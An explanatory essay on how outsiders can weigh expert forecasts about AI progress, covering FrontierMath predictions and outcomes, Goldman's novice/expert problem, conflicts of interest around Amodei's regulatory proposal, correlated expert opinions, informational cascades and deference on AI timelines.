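Neither of these remarks gives a number of years. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who later wrote problems for the hardest tier recalls a more definite expectation at the launch, that the test would be "safe for years" and that machines would not get past 5%. The mathematician was recalling this two years later and already knew the outcome.

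Models scored 10% to 25% on FrontierMath within months. They reached about 41% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which Epoch AI added because models were solving the original problems so quickly.

Gowers also said that the problems seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That was true for people, but some Olympiad problems were harder for AI, so a mathematician's sense of difficulty was a poor guide to the order in which AI would solve problems. In early 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that OpenAI's o3-mini model scored 32% on FrontierMath with a programming tool but, as far as its writer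 knew, couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem. One reason may be that a FrontierMath answer is a number or formula that a computer can check, while most Olympiad problems require a proof.

The people who built the test also misjudged the accuracy of their own answer key. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues had second reviewers check a random sample of the problems and estimated that about one in 20 contained an error. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the errors were probably minor, and the two figures may not count the same things. A model gets no credit for a correct solution when the official answer is wrong, so the repairs may account for part of the rise to 94%.

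### Dates for automated mathematics

Around the time of the launch, Epoch AI also interviewed Tao, Gowers, Richard Borcherds (also a Fields medallist) and the Olympiad expert Evan Chen about the future of mathematical research. All four agreed that AI could in principle take it over. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people in about ten years. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, though he could imagine full automation within a decade if someone organised a "Manhattan project" for it.

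AI systems were solving research problems by themselves within two years. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. The problems had known solutions that had not been publicised. The best system solved nine. AI has also solved problems that no human had. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists several from the summer of 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which a mathematician found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Todd writes that in September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that carry a million dollars each, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

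Tao's forecast was wrong if "unassisted research" means settling new questions alone, but if it means doing most of what mathematicians do, the forecast could still prove right because its deadline hasn't passed. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems, which Bloom had picked from the Erdős list for their interest and difficulty, and the best model solved 3%. They also cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao complained that companies announce AI's successes but not its failures. The forecaster has the same problem when a colleague repeats one chemist's dismissal without saying how many chemists he asked.

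The reasons the mathematicians gave in 2024 help explain why their predicted dates were too late. Tao said that AI was bad at learning from a failed attempt, and Chen said that specialised areas offered little training material. Both fairly described the systems of that time, but none of the four mathematicians mentioned a possible remedy from outside their field, which was to use reinforcement learning to reward a model for successful chains of reasoning. Epoch AI added this remedy, which OpenAI had already started to use, and Todd counts reinforcement learning among the four main drivers of progress since then.

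Borcherds told Epoch AI that he gave little weight to mathematicians who say AI will never be able to do certain things because it doesn't really understand. Strong chess players had told him the same about computers and chess 20 or 30 years earlier. In effect, he put these mathematicians in the same row of the table as the chemist who dismisses everything unfamiliar.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

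Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, compared a range of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd calculates that listeners should have expected anything these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

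| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, more bullish than most | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached by April 2026 |
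| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated |

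AI researchers made the least accurate forecast, shown in the last row. Borcherds, who doesn't build AI, was much closer with his estimate of ten years, even though he was predicting something harder than the solution of one problem. He is one person, so this doesn't show that mathematicians forecast AI better than AI researchers do. But in this case, knowing about AI helped less than knowing mathematics, or perhaps less than remembering the example of the chess players.

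Todd, who also underestimated the pace of progress, offers two explanations for the slow forecasts. The first is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and many people split the difference between the old trend and the new one. The second is that people misread low scores. When a score grows by a steady proportion, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees 2% become 4% and adds two points each time will expect 12% after four more steps, while someone who doubles the score each time will expect 64%.

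The ranking of the groups deserves some caution because it covers 18 months in which nearly all the surprises were toward faster progress. In such a period, the most bullish group comes out on top whether or not it knows more than the others. Todd also scored forecasts despite having a stake in them, though this seems to have done little harm, since the two that missed badly were both too slow and the article says so.

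Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Why one correction won't fit every expert

Adjusting experts' forecasts based on one past error can make other forecasts worse. A listener who concludes from the virology test that biologists underestimate AI might double the odds of their next forecast. That would raise the virologists' 40% forecast for novices with AI to 57%, further from the true 5.2%. If she instead learned from the trial to divide forecasts by about eight, she would lower Todd's 32% forecast for FrontierMath to 4%, but AI scored 94%.

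Choosing the right group of people doesn't solve the problem either. The superforecasters were the most accurate group in the laboratory trial and the least accurate in Todd's comparison, possibly because they tended to expect less from AI than the other groups did. Low expectations helped them in the trial, where AI was less useful than everyone expected, but hurt them in Todd's comparison, where AI improved faster than expected.

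The type of outcome an expert is predicting is a more useful guide to accuracy. On tests with fixed answers, AI has mostly improved faster than experts expected. When the outcome depends on people using AI in hands-on work or in an organisation, forecasts have been about right, as with GDP, or too high, as with the novices. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was also too high.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was 40%, and models reached 40.7%. The forecasters had o3's score of 24% to start from, far above the 2% that models had reached a few months earlier. The survey's median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low.

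The trial's forecasters may now be overcorrecting. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is hardly any change, given how much models have improved on tests. They may be right, since the obstacles at the bench may have little to do with the models, but they would have been less sure if AI had happened to do better in 2025.

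All of these forecasts except the mathematicians' interviews and reactions were answers to fixed questions, and the forecasters knew that someone would score them. Hallway remarks have neither advantage, so they are probably less accurate, but nobody has scored a sample of hallway remarks about AI to check. Anecdotes can't replace such a sample, because people have much more reason to remember dismissals that turned out wrong than ones that turned out right. For example, Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". People remember that exchange because Marcus's dismissal turned out so badly.

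## How an outsider can judge which expert to trust

Anyone who read Marcus's July 2025 reply to Schmidt saw two well-known people give opposite answers and couldn't wait a year for the result. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem and compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether a novice can make similar checks on people who claim to know a subject.

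Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. How much each one helps depends on the dispute.

Suppose the ammonia forecaster meets two more people at her conference. An engineer at an AI company tells her that by the end of 2028, AI systems will plan and run most of the experiments in an ordinary catalysis laboratory. A computer science professor who often criticises the industry says they won't. Both have doctorates in machine learning.

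### Goldman's five sources

Goldman's first source is the experts' arguments, which a listener can sometimes judge for herself.

The engineer argues from the pace of progress, relying on observations like Amodei's in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years ago and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The forecaster can roughly check that. But the engineer's argument also requires AI to advance in laboratory work as it has in programming, and she has reasons to doubt that it will. You can usually see within seconds whether a program runs, while a catalyst may take days to test, and in the 2025 laboratory trial AI didn't help more beginners finish the core tasks. She still doesn't know who is right, but she knows to ask both experts whether progress in laboratory work will follow the same path as programming.

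An outsider who can't judge the arguments between a professor and an engineer can still watch how each handles objections. If the professor answers every point the engineer makes and he can't answer hers, that is some sign that she knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that the speaker has practised. In AI debates, the engineer may also have a good answer that his employer forbids him to give.

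Agreement from other experts helps her little here, because the engineer's colleagues will mostly side with him and the professor's with her, and people who share sources add less evidence than the same number of independent experts would. Credentials help even less. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, because established members of a field certify that someone has learned its methods and basic facts. Both speakers' doctorates certify training in machine learning but not in chemistry or forecasting. The degrees would give her a reason to ignore a third speaker with no training, but not to trust one of these two over the other.

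Interests are often easy to discover, but both speakers have them. The engineer probably owns shares in his company, and the professor has a reputation as a sceptic to protect.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about which expert to trust. A novice can learn whether an expert was right even if she couldn't have worked out the answer herself, because a statement that is beyond her at one time can be obvious later. In 2000, few people could have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Someone who keeps predicting such things correctly must know something the rest of us don't.

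Forecasts about AI capabilities can be checked much sooner than that. The forecaster can search for what the engineer and the professor predicted in 2024 about 2026. Even a short record helps. If one of them is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, and each has answered five yes-or-no questions, the more accurate one will have the higher score about 76% of the time and the lower score only 8% of the time. But five dated predictions from each of them are hard to find. She also has to remember that after a period of fast progress, anyone who always expects fast progress will have a good record.

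### Levy's case for abandoning the problem

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use these sources and that they are sensible. But he argues that they can't help someone who doesn't already know whom to trust, because applying them carefully takes the expertise the novice lacks.

Agreement among experts counts for more when they reach their views separately. But scientists have to rely on one another, and how much they should do so varies by subfield, so an outsider can't tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Conflicts of interest are also hard for an outsider to judge. Climate sceptics may have money from industry, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants, and a novice needs to know how research funding works to see why the two cases differ. Credentials don't settle long disputes either, because there are usually impressive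 people on both sides. Those who spread doubt about established science could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

Levy concludes that a novice who decides which expert is right is doing much the same as Ballantyne's trespassing expert, with even less preparation. In his account, people trust the experts endorsed by institutions they already trust, whether those are the best-known universities and newspapers or others. Checking credentials more diligently won't help anyone who started with the wrong institutions. He says the only correct advice is to "trust well", and admits that this may not be very useful.

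Levy's main examples are climate change and Covid. On climate change, a reader who trusts mainstream institutions will reach the right answer, because those institutions agree. They don't agree on catastrophic risk from AI. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, but Bengio is deeply worried and LeCun is not. A reader who trusts universities, prizes and major newspapers will hear both views from people and institutions she has good reason to trust. Levy's doubts about the five sources therefore apply more strongly to AI risk, but his own advice doesn't help her choose between the two views.

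Worsnip reports that the philosopher Michael Huemer instead recommends suspending judgment. Huemer argues that if the experts are widely split, the question must be very hard, and a layperson who expects to solve it alone is being arrogant. Suspending judgment is reasonable for a spectator, but a forecaster has to give a number and an official has to approve or refuse a budget. They can still follow the spirit of the advice by choosing a probability between the two camps' estimates. Levy's argument is much weaker against this approach than against declaring one camp right, since dividing confidence roughly between experts takes less knowledge than choosing between them.

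He also underrates track records for questions about what AI can do. He argues that if a record were clear enough for novices to use, the dispute would already be over. But the same people keep entering new disputes about AI capabilities. The 2025 argument over AI and mathematics has been settled, and its participants are now making predictions about something else, so how their earlier claims turned out is evidence about the new ones.

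Levy's objection works better for warnings of danger. He observes that a driver can see whether new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon is like a mechanic's advice to replace the pads. If the company adds safeguards and no attack follows, those who gave the warning will credit the safeguards, the sceptics will say there was never a danger, and an outsider can't tell which is true.

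### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often have an intuition but no argument for it. In 2009 the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had expected to disagree about such intuitions, found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure he understood each one, then learned from the training school's results that his assessments were nearly worthless.

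*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, describes skilled intuition as a form of recognition that requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. The regularities can be statistical, as in poker, where a skilled player still loses some hands.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found cues that weren't yet in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the regularity condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term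 political forecasts were no better than those of well-read amateurs, and Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible.

A person can have skilled intuition about one task but not another. Auditors, for example, are good at judging accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. The table roughly applies their conditions to people who appear in AI debates.

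| Intuition | Regular environment? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A virologist feels that a cell culture is going wrong | Yes | Within days, hundreds of times |
| A virologist feels that unsupervised beginners could do the work | Partly | Rare, since most beginners have a supervisor |
| An AI engineer feels that a training run will fail | Mostly | Within hours or weeks, many times |
| An AI researcher feels that next year's models will manage a task | Partly, since methods change | Yearly, a few times |
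| Anyone has a feeling about AI in 2036 | Unknown | None until 2036 |

If a virologist looks at a dish and says the experiment won't work, the forecaster should usually believe her, even if she can't explain why. The second row may help explain why virologists overestimated the beginners in the 2025 trial.

Nobody has skilled intuition about AI ten years ahead, however long they have worked on it. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist and has worked on AI since 2014, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He is one of the few people with experience in both subjects, but he has never watched such a decade unfold and learned from the result. Neither have the sceptics who feel sure it won't happen. Either side may have good arguments, and a listener should judge them on their merits.

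People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease. People judging AI can face milder versions of this problem. A sceptic who gives up on a chatbot after one bad answer never finds out that a later model gets it right, and an engineer who sees mainly the demonstrations his company chose to show may never see the failures.

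An expert's confidence is no guide to whether to trust them, because it depends more on how well their information fits together than on how good the information is. The engineer and the professor may sound equally certain about 2036, and the forecaster can ignore that certainty.

### What a stake does to a verdict

Company staff know things that outsiders don't, because they use models before release, see which training runs failed and hear what their colleagues expect. But many own shares that will rise if the public believes in rapid progress. Critics have interests too. A professor may have built a career on scepticism, a safety organisation may find it easier to raise money when donors are frightened, and a radiologist who says that AI can't replace radiologists is defending their own income.

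Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups covered equally good drugs, the non-profit studies were accurate and companies never criticised a good drug, then 38 of every 100 company studies should have been unfavourable, but only five were. Of the other 95, 33 (35%) would have covered drugs that deserved criticism. A company's approval would therefore lower the probability that a drug deserved criticism only from 38% to 35%, while a company's criticism would make it certain. The real effect of funding may be smaller, because companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

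The same asymmetry applies to the engineer and the professor. The forecaster gives the claim about laboratories a 40% chance before she speaks to either. These rates are invented:

| Speaker | Says "yes" if the claim is true | Says "yes" if it is false | Her belief after "yes" | Her belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 95% | 80% | 44% | 14% |
| Engineer who has tested an unreleased system | 95% | 30% | 68% | 5% |
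| Professor | 40% | 10% | 73% | 31% |

If the engineer says yes and the professor says no, as expected, and their errors are unrelated, the outsider's estimate falls only from 40% to 35%. It changes much more if either of them says the opposite of what their interests suggest. Many courts that exclude hearsay make an exception for statements against the speaker's interest, for much the same reason.

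The middle row shows the value of private information. This engineer has the same shares, but he has seen the system at work and is less likely to say yes if it can't do the job. The forecaster can't tell which engineer she is talking to, but she can ask what he has tried and what went wrong. If he can't discuss it, she has to guess between 44% and 68%.

An expert's stake in a question affects how much weight a bare verdict deserves, because a listener who accepts the verdict is relying on the expert. An argument doesn't depend on the speaker in the same way, since a sound argument from the engineer would be just as sound from the professor. The engineer's stake is still a reason to look for what he left out and to be careful with any premise that only he can check.

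### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined legislation on frontier AI. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's. It would also limit how soon companies could use a new model to improve the next one, and set a pace for the frontier as a whole. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself.

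The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most from the proposed rules. That is a fair question, and some supporters of regulation share the worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames unregulated competition for pushing AI towards the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, yet doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. Since both writers want regulation, their doubts carry more weight than an opponent's would. Sacks also has interests, as a Trump adviser and longtime technology investor.

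A rule can make AI safer and also help the company that proposed it, so showing that Anthropic would benefit doesn't show that the rules are bad. The charge of self-interest is more useful when applied to one rule at a time. Audits cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a big one, so the worry has some force there. The limit on using new models to improve the next ones would first slow whichever company is ahead, which by Karpf's account was Anthropic, though it would also slow a rival about to overtake. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, which counts against the idea that the plan helps Anthropic alone, but the plan could still protect the largest companies from newcomers.

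An accusation of self-interest can also fit any proposal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes Amodei for offering too little. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei has offered to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. A cynic could say that Amodei asks for strict rules to hurt competitors, or that he asks for weak ones to protect revenue. If the cynic would find a selfish motive behind any proposal, finding one behind this proposal doesn't help a listener judge it.

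Readers should give different weight to different claims in Amodei's essay. He writes that, with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Coming from someone whose company sells AI, the bare claim deserves little weight. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, which outsiders can't easily check. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Because this is awkward for a company that says it leads in order to make the industry safer, it deserves more weight than his next claim, that Anthropic's record supports its strategy.

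Amodei's call to slow down looks like testimony against interest too, but that depends on how much he gives up. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have thought the sacrifice was large. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful can also help sell it, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse his company of hype.

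The evaluators may be the most useful part of the plan for an outsider. Levy thinks societies should build institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise, rather than teach novices to pick experts. Trade associations and stock exchanges did this once buyers could no longer know every seller. An evaluator inside a company would have the engineer's information but, unlike him, no shares in it. Anthropic says it has begun working with some evaluators. Before relying on their reports, an outsider should find out who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they can publish bad news without the company's permission.

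## When many experts agree

People who want to settle an argument about AI usually cite several experts, because several people are less likely to be wrong than one. The difference depends on how the experts came to agree.

The ammonia forecaster lowered her estimate from 40% to 20% when one chemist said "impossible." If two more chemists independently said the same, her estimate would fall to 3%. But if they were just repeating the first, she would have heard only one opinion and should stay at 20%.

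Usually she won't know which of these happened. Suppose there is an even chance that all three are repeating the same review article, which is as reliable as one chemist. She should then end at about 14%, much closer to the answer for one opinion than for three. Chemists who repeat one article always agree, while three independent chemists often wouldn't, so their agreement raises the chance of a shared source from 50% to 65%.

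### Followers and checkers

Goldman explains why a follower adds nothing by imagining a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, the weight of a disciple's agreement is another likelihood ratio:

P(disciple agrees | guru said it, and it is true) / P(disciple agrees | guru said it, and it is false)

A blind disciple agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the listener's belief shouldn't change. Goldman points out that the same is true of a disciple who repeats the guru only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

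The second chemist's agreement is evidence if he is more likely to agree when the first chemist is right. Suppose he reads the first chemist's reasons, finds the flaw in half of all mistaken dismissals and never objects to a correct one. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 11%. Agreement from a completely independent second chemist would have lowered it to 9%, so a careful reader of someone else's argument can be nearly as informative as an independent expert. If he finds the flaw in only one of every ten mistaken dismissals, her estimate should fall only to 18%.

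Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. Lackey also denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* presents her argument using the example of Chad, a student who copies a logic answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad first satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is. If he would have copied anyone, his opinion is worthless, but Lackey says this is because he is irrational, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

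Barnett replies that the test should be whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. If you didn't know how Chad's check on Beth would turn out, his copying her answer shows that she passed, so you should trust the answer more. You learn nothing new from the copying if you already knew she had passed. That seems right, and it keeps what is valuable in Lackey's point. Outsiders have some reason to trust the report behind an AI forecast when a researcher adopts the forecast after examining the report closely, but almost none when the researcher adopts it because colleagues did.

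By Barnett's test, even people who have never spoken to each other can count as one opinion. He imagines millions of people who judge a chick's sex by how it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One woman uses head movements instead, which work equally well. If the millions say "male" and she says "female", an onlooker should be split 50–50, because the millions count as one opinion. Likewise, if forecasters on three continents all extend the same graph of computing power, a misleading graph would mislead them all, even if they have nothing else in common.

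Someone can also be the most reliable person in a group and still add no new information. In another of Barnett's cases, a student asks three independent friends and adopts the majority answer. She is the best person to copy from if you can see only one paper, but you learn nothing from her answer if you have already seen the other three. The same is true of a forecaster who averages other people's published forecasts.

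### Why ten experts may be worth two

Even when experts don't copy one another, most have read many of the same papers and had similar teachers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) explains their result.

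Suppose, for simplicity, that *n* equally good experts each estimate a number, such as the year in which AI will reach some milestone. Each estimate is the true value plus an error with variance *s*². Any two errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The variance of the average's error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², so the result is

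*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent experts has an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so no number of experts with this correlation is worth more than 2 independent ones. In the table, each expert alone is typically wrong by 10 years.

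| Correlation | Ten experts are worth | Any number are worth at most | Typical spread of their estimates | Typical error of the ten's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit | 10 years | 3 years |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 9.5 years | 4 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8 years | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 7 years | 7 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 4.5 years | 9 years |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. When experts' errors are highly correlated, their answers are close together, but their average is hardly better than one person's guess. Their disagreements show only the part of the error that differs between them, and the shared part stays hidden until the correct answer is known. Before the result of the virology test came in, for example, the forecasters' answers could not have shown how much of their mistake they shared.

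The formula is hard to apply because nobody can measure *r* for a question that is still open. A listener has to guess it from how the experts did on similar questions, or from how much of their reading and training they share.

She can use even a rough guess of the correlation to decide whom to ask next. If she has ten chemists whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh raises their combined worth from 1.82 to 1.83 independent chemists. Someone equally accurate whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds 1, about 66 times as much. Even if this person's typical error is twice as large as a chemist's, they add 0.25, still about 16 times as much as the eleventh chemist.

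### How a cascade starts

Experts can also agree because they hear one another's verdicts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe how this can happen even when everyone is rational and nobody wants to conform.

Suppose scientists around a table take turns saying only "yes" or "no" to whether a laboratory project is worth funding. Good and bad projects are equally common. Each scientist has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time.

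1. The first scientist says what her evidence suggests.
2. The second can work out the first's evidence from her answer. If his own agrees, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both said "no", the third says "no" whatever her own evidence is. The second "no" probably reflects real evidence, though it may be a coin toss, and together the two outweigh her single piece.
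4. The fourth knows that the third would have said "no" regardless, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says "no", as does everyone after him.

If the first two disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. A cascade has started by the third speaker 79% of the time, and in about a quarter of all cases it settles on the wrong answer. So a thousand scientists who answer in turn do little better than one scientist alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If the same thousand wrote down their answers before anyone spoke, the majority would almost certainly be right.

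A respected expert who speaks first makes this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows, and the group's answer rests on one piece of evidence. If the later speakers are all equally well informed, those from the third onward are better off when the first is slightly less informed than the rest, because the second then relies on his own evidence and reveals it. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that groups hear from the least informed people first, though they doubt groups would do this on their own.

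Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. One public finding, even one weaker than a single person's private evidence, can make the next person think for themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that a line of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time will settle on the right answer 81% of the time if there are no public findings. An average of one public finding along the way raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. An opinion that thousands of people have held for years can therefore collapse after a modest result, even if no one was careless.

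All this depends on people hearing verdicts without reasons or degrees of confidence. If they heard each other's evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change the group's mind. Sharing probabilities also helps, because others can see when someone's own evidence moves her from 30% to 35%, which they would miss if she just said "no" both times. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that groups usually converge on the right choice when people can choose from a continuous range. A community whose members share probabilities should therefore suffer less from cascades, provided they know what went into each number.

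### Whose AI timelines people repeat

People who work on AI safety exchange probabilities, especially about "timelines", or estimates of when AI will reach some advanced level. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quote a timeline have worked it out for themselves. If so, everyone is adjusting to everyone else's views as if they were independent, though they all rest on the knowledge of "the same (e.g.) ten people".

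Clarke expected people to become too confident, because they would think they had more evidence than they do. The community might also believe it had more or less settled the question, and groups of people who talk to each other would drift towards similar dates for no good reason. Clarke asked people to replace a bare "median 2040" with something like "I just defer to" a named researcher, or with an admission that they don't know whom to defer to.

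The post gave no data to support its suspicion, so Clarke ran a survey alongside it in October 2022, asking people which sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Users of two online forums sent 91 replies. The two most common answers were the respondent's own impression and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the subject. Each was given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, all well ahead of everyone else.

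These five people hold fewer than five independent opinions. When Clarke and a collaborator grouped respondents' answers by shared assumptions, they put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster, which they named after the funder Open Philanthropy. However, respondents named a wider range of people than Clarke had expected, and more of them claimed a view of their own. We can't tell from the survey how many really had one, because respondents chose whether to take part, it flatters people to say that they think independently, and the survey didn't define how much thinking makes an impression one's own. Some of the less popular sources probably also defer to the popular ones.

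Heavy reliance on one report matters most if the report is wrong. Cotra's report, Bio Anchors, estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need. In the comments on Clarke's post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the same method would have badly overestimated the computing power needed for AI to match the parts of the brain that handle vision and language. Another defended Bio Anchors as the best public model by many measures, but agreed that its computing requirements were more than ten times too high. If they were right, everyone who relied on the report expected advanced AI too late, and a poll of them would have shown misleading agreement on a date.

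When many people's agreement traces back to one person, it counts as only one opinion, but that person can still be a good source. A commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI was about to reach a certain threshold. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so, and those people said they had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the threshold about a year later.

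### Arguments for deferring more and less

Many people in this community support keeping an independent impression separate from a view adjusted for other people's opinions, and saying which one is being given. The independent impression is more useful to others. Suppose two forecasters, a woman and a man, both start at 20%, study separate evidence and reach 50% and 40% respectively. She should then move up to 73%, even though his number is lower than hers, because his evidence also favours the claim. But if he saw no evidence of his own and reached 40% by moving towards her 50%, she should stay at 50%. She can't tell the two cases apart unless he tells her how he reached his number.

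People may not know whether they are deferring. One commenter on Clarke's post argued that someone who hears "AI is N years away" followed by technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them, when they mostly just trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments. Clarke replied to a related comment that accepting an argument because you find it convincing isn't deference. That definition is sensible, but it doesn't help people who can't tell whether the argument convinced them.

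Members who want more deference argue that nearly everyone overrates their own judgment, and that a newcomer who disagrees with people who have spent thousands of hours on a question is probably missing something. Members who want less say that nobody has a long record of predicting when unprecedented technology will arrive, so it isn't clear who the experts are. Deferring to a forecasting website, to Yudkowsky or to the typical machine learning professor would give very different answers, and choosing between them already takes judgment. People who adopt an estimate without the reasoning behind it also don't know how to revise it when the evidence changes.

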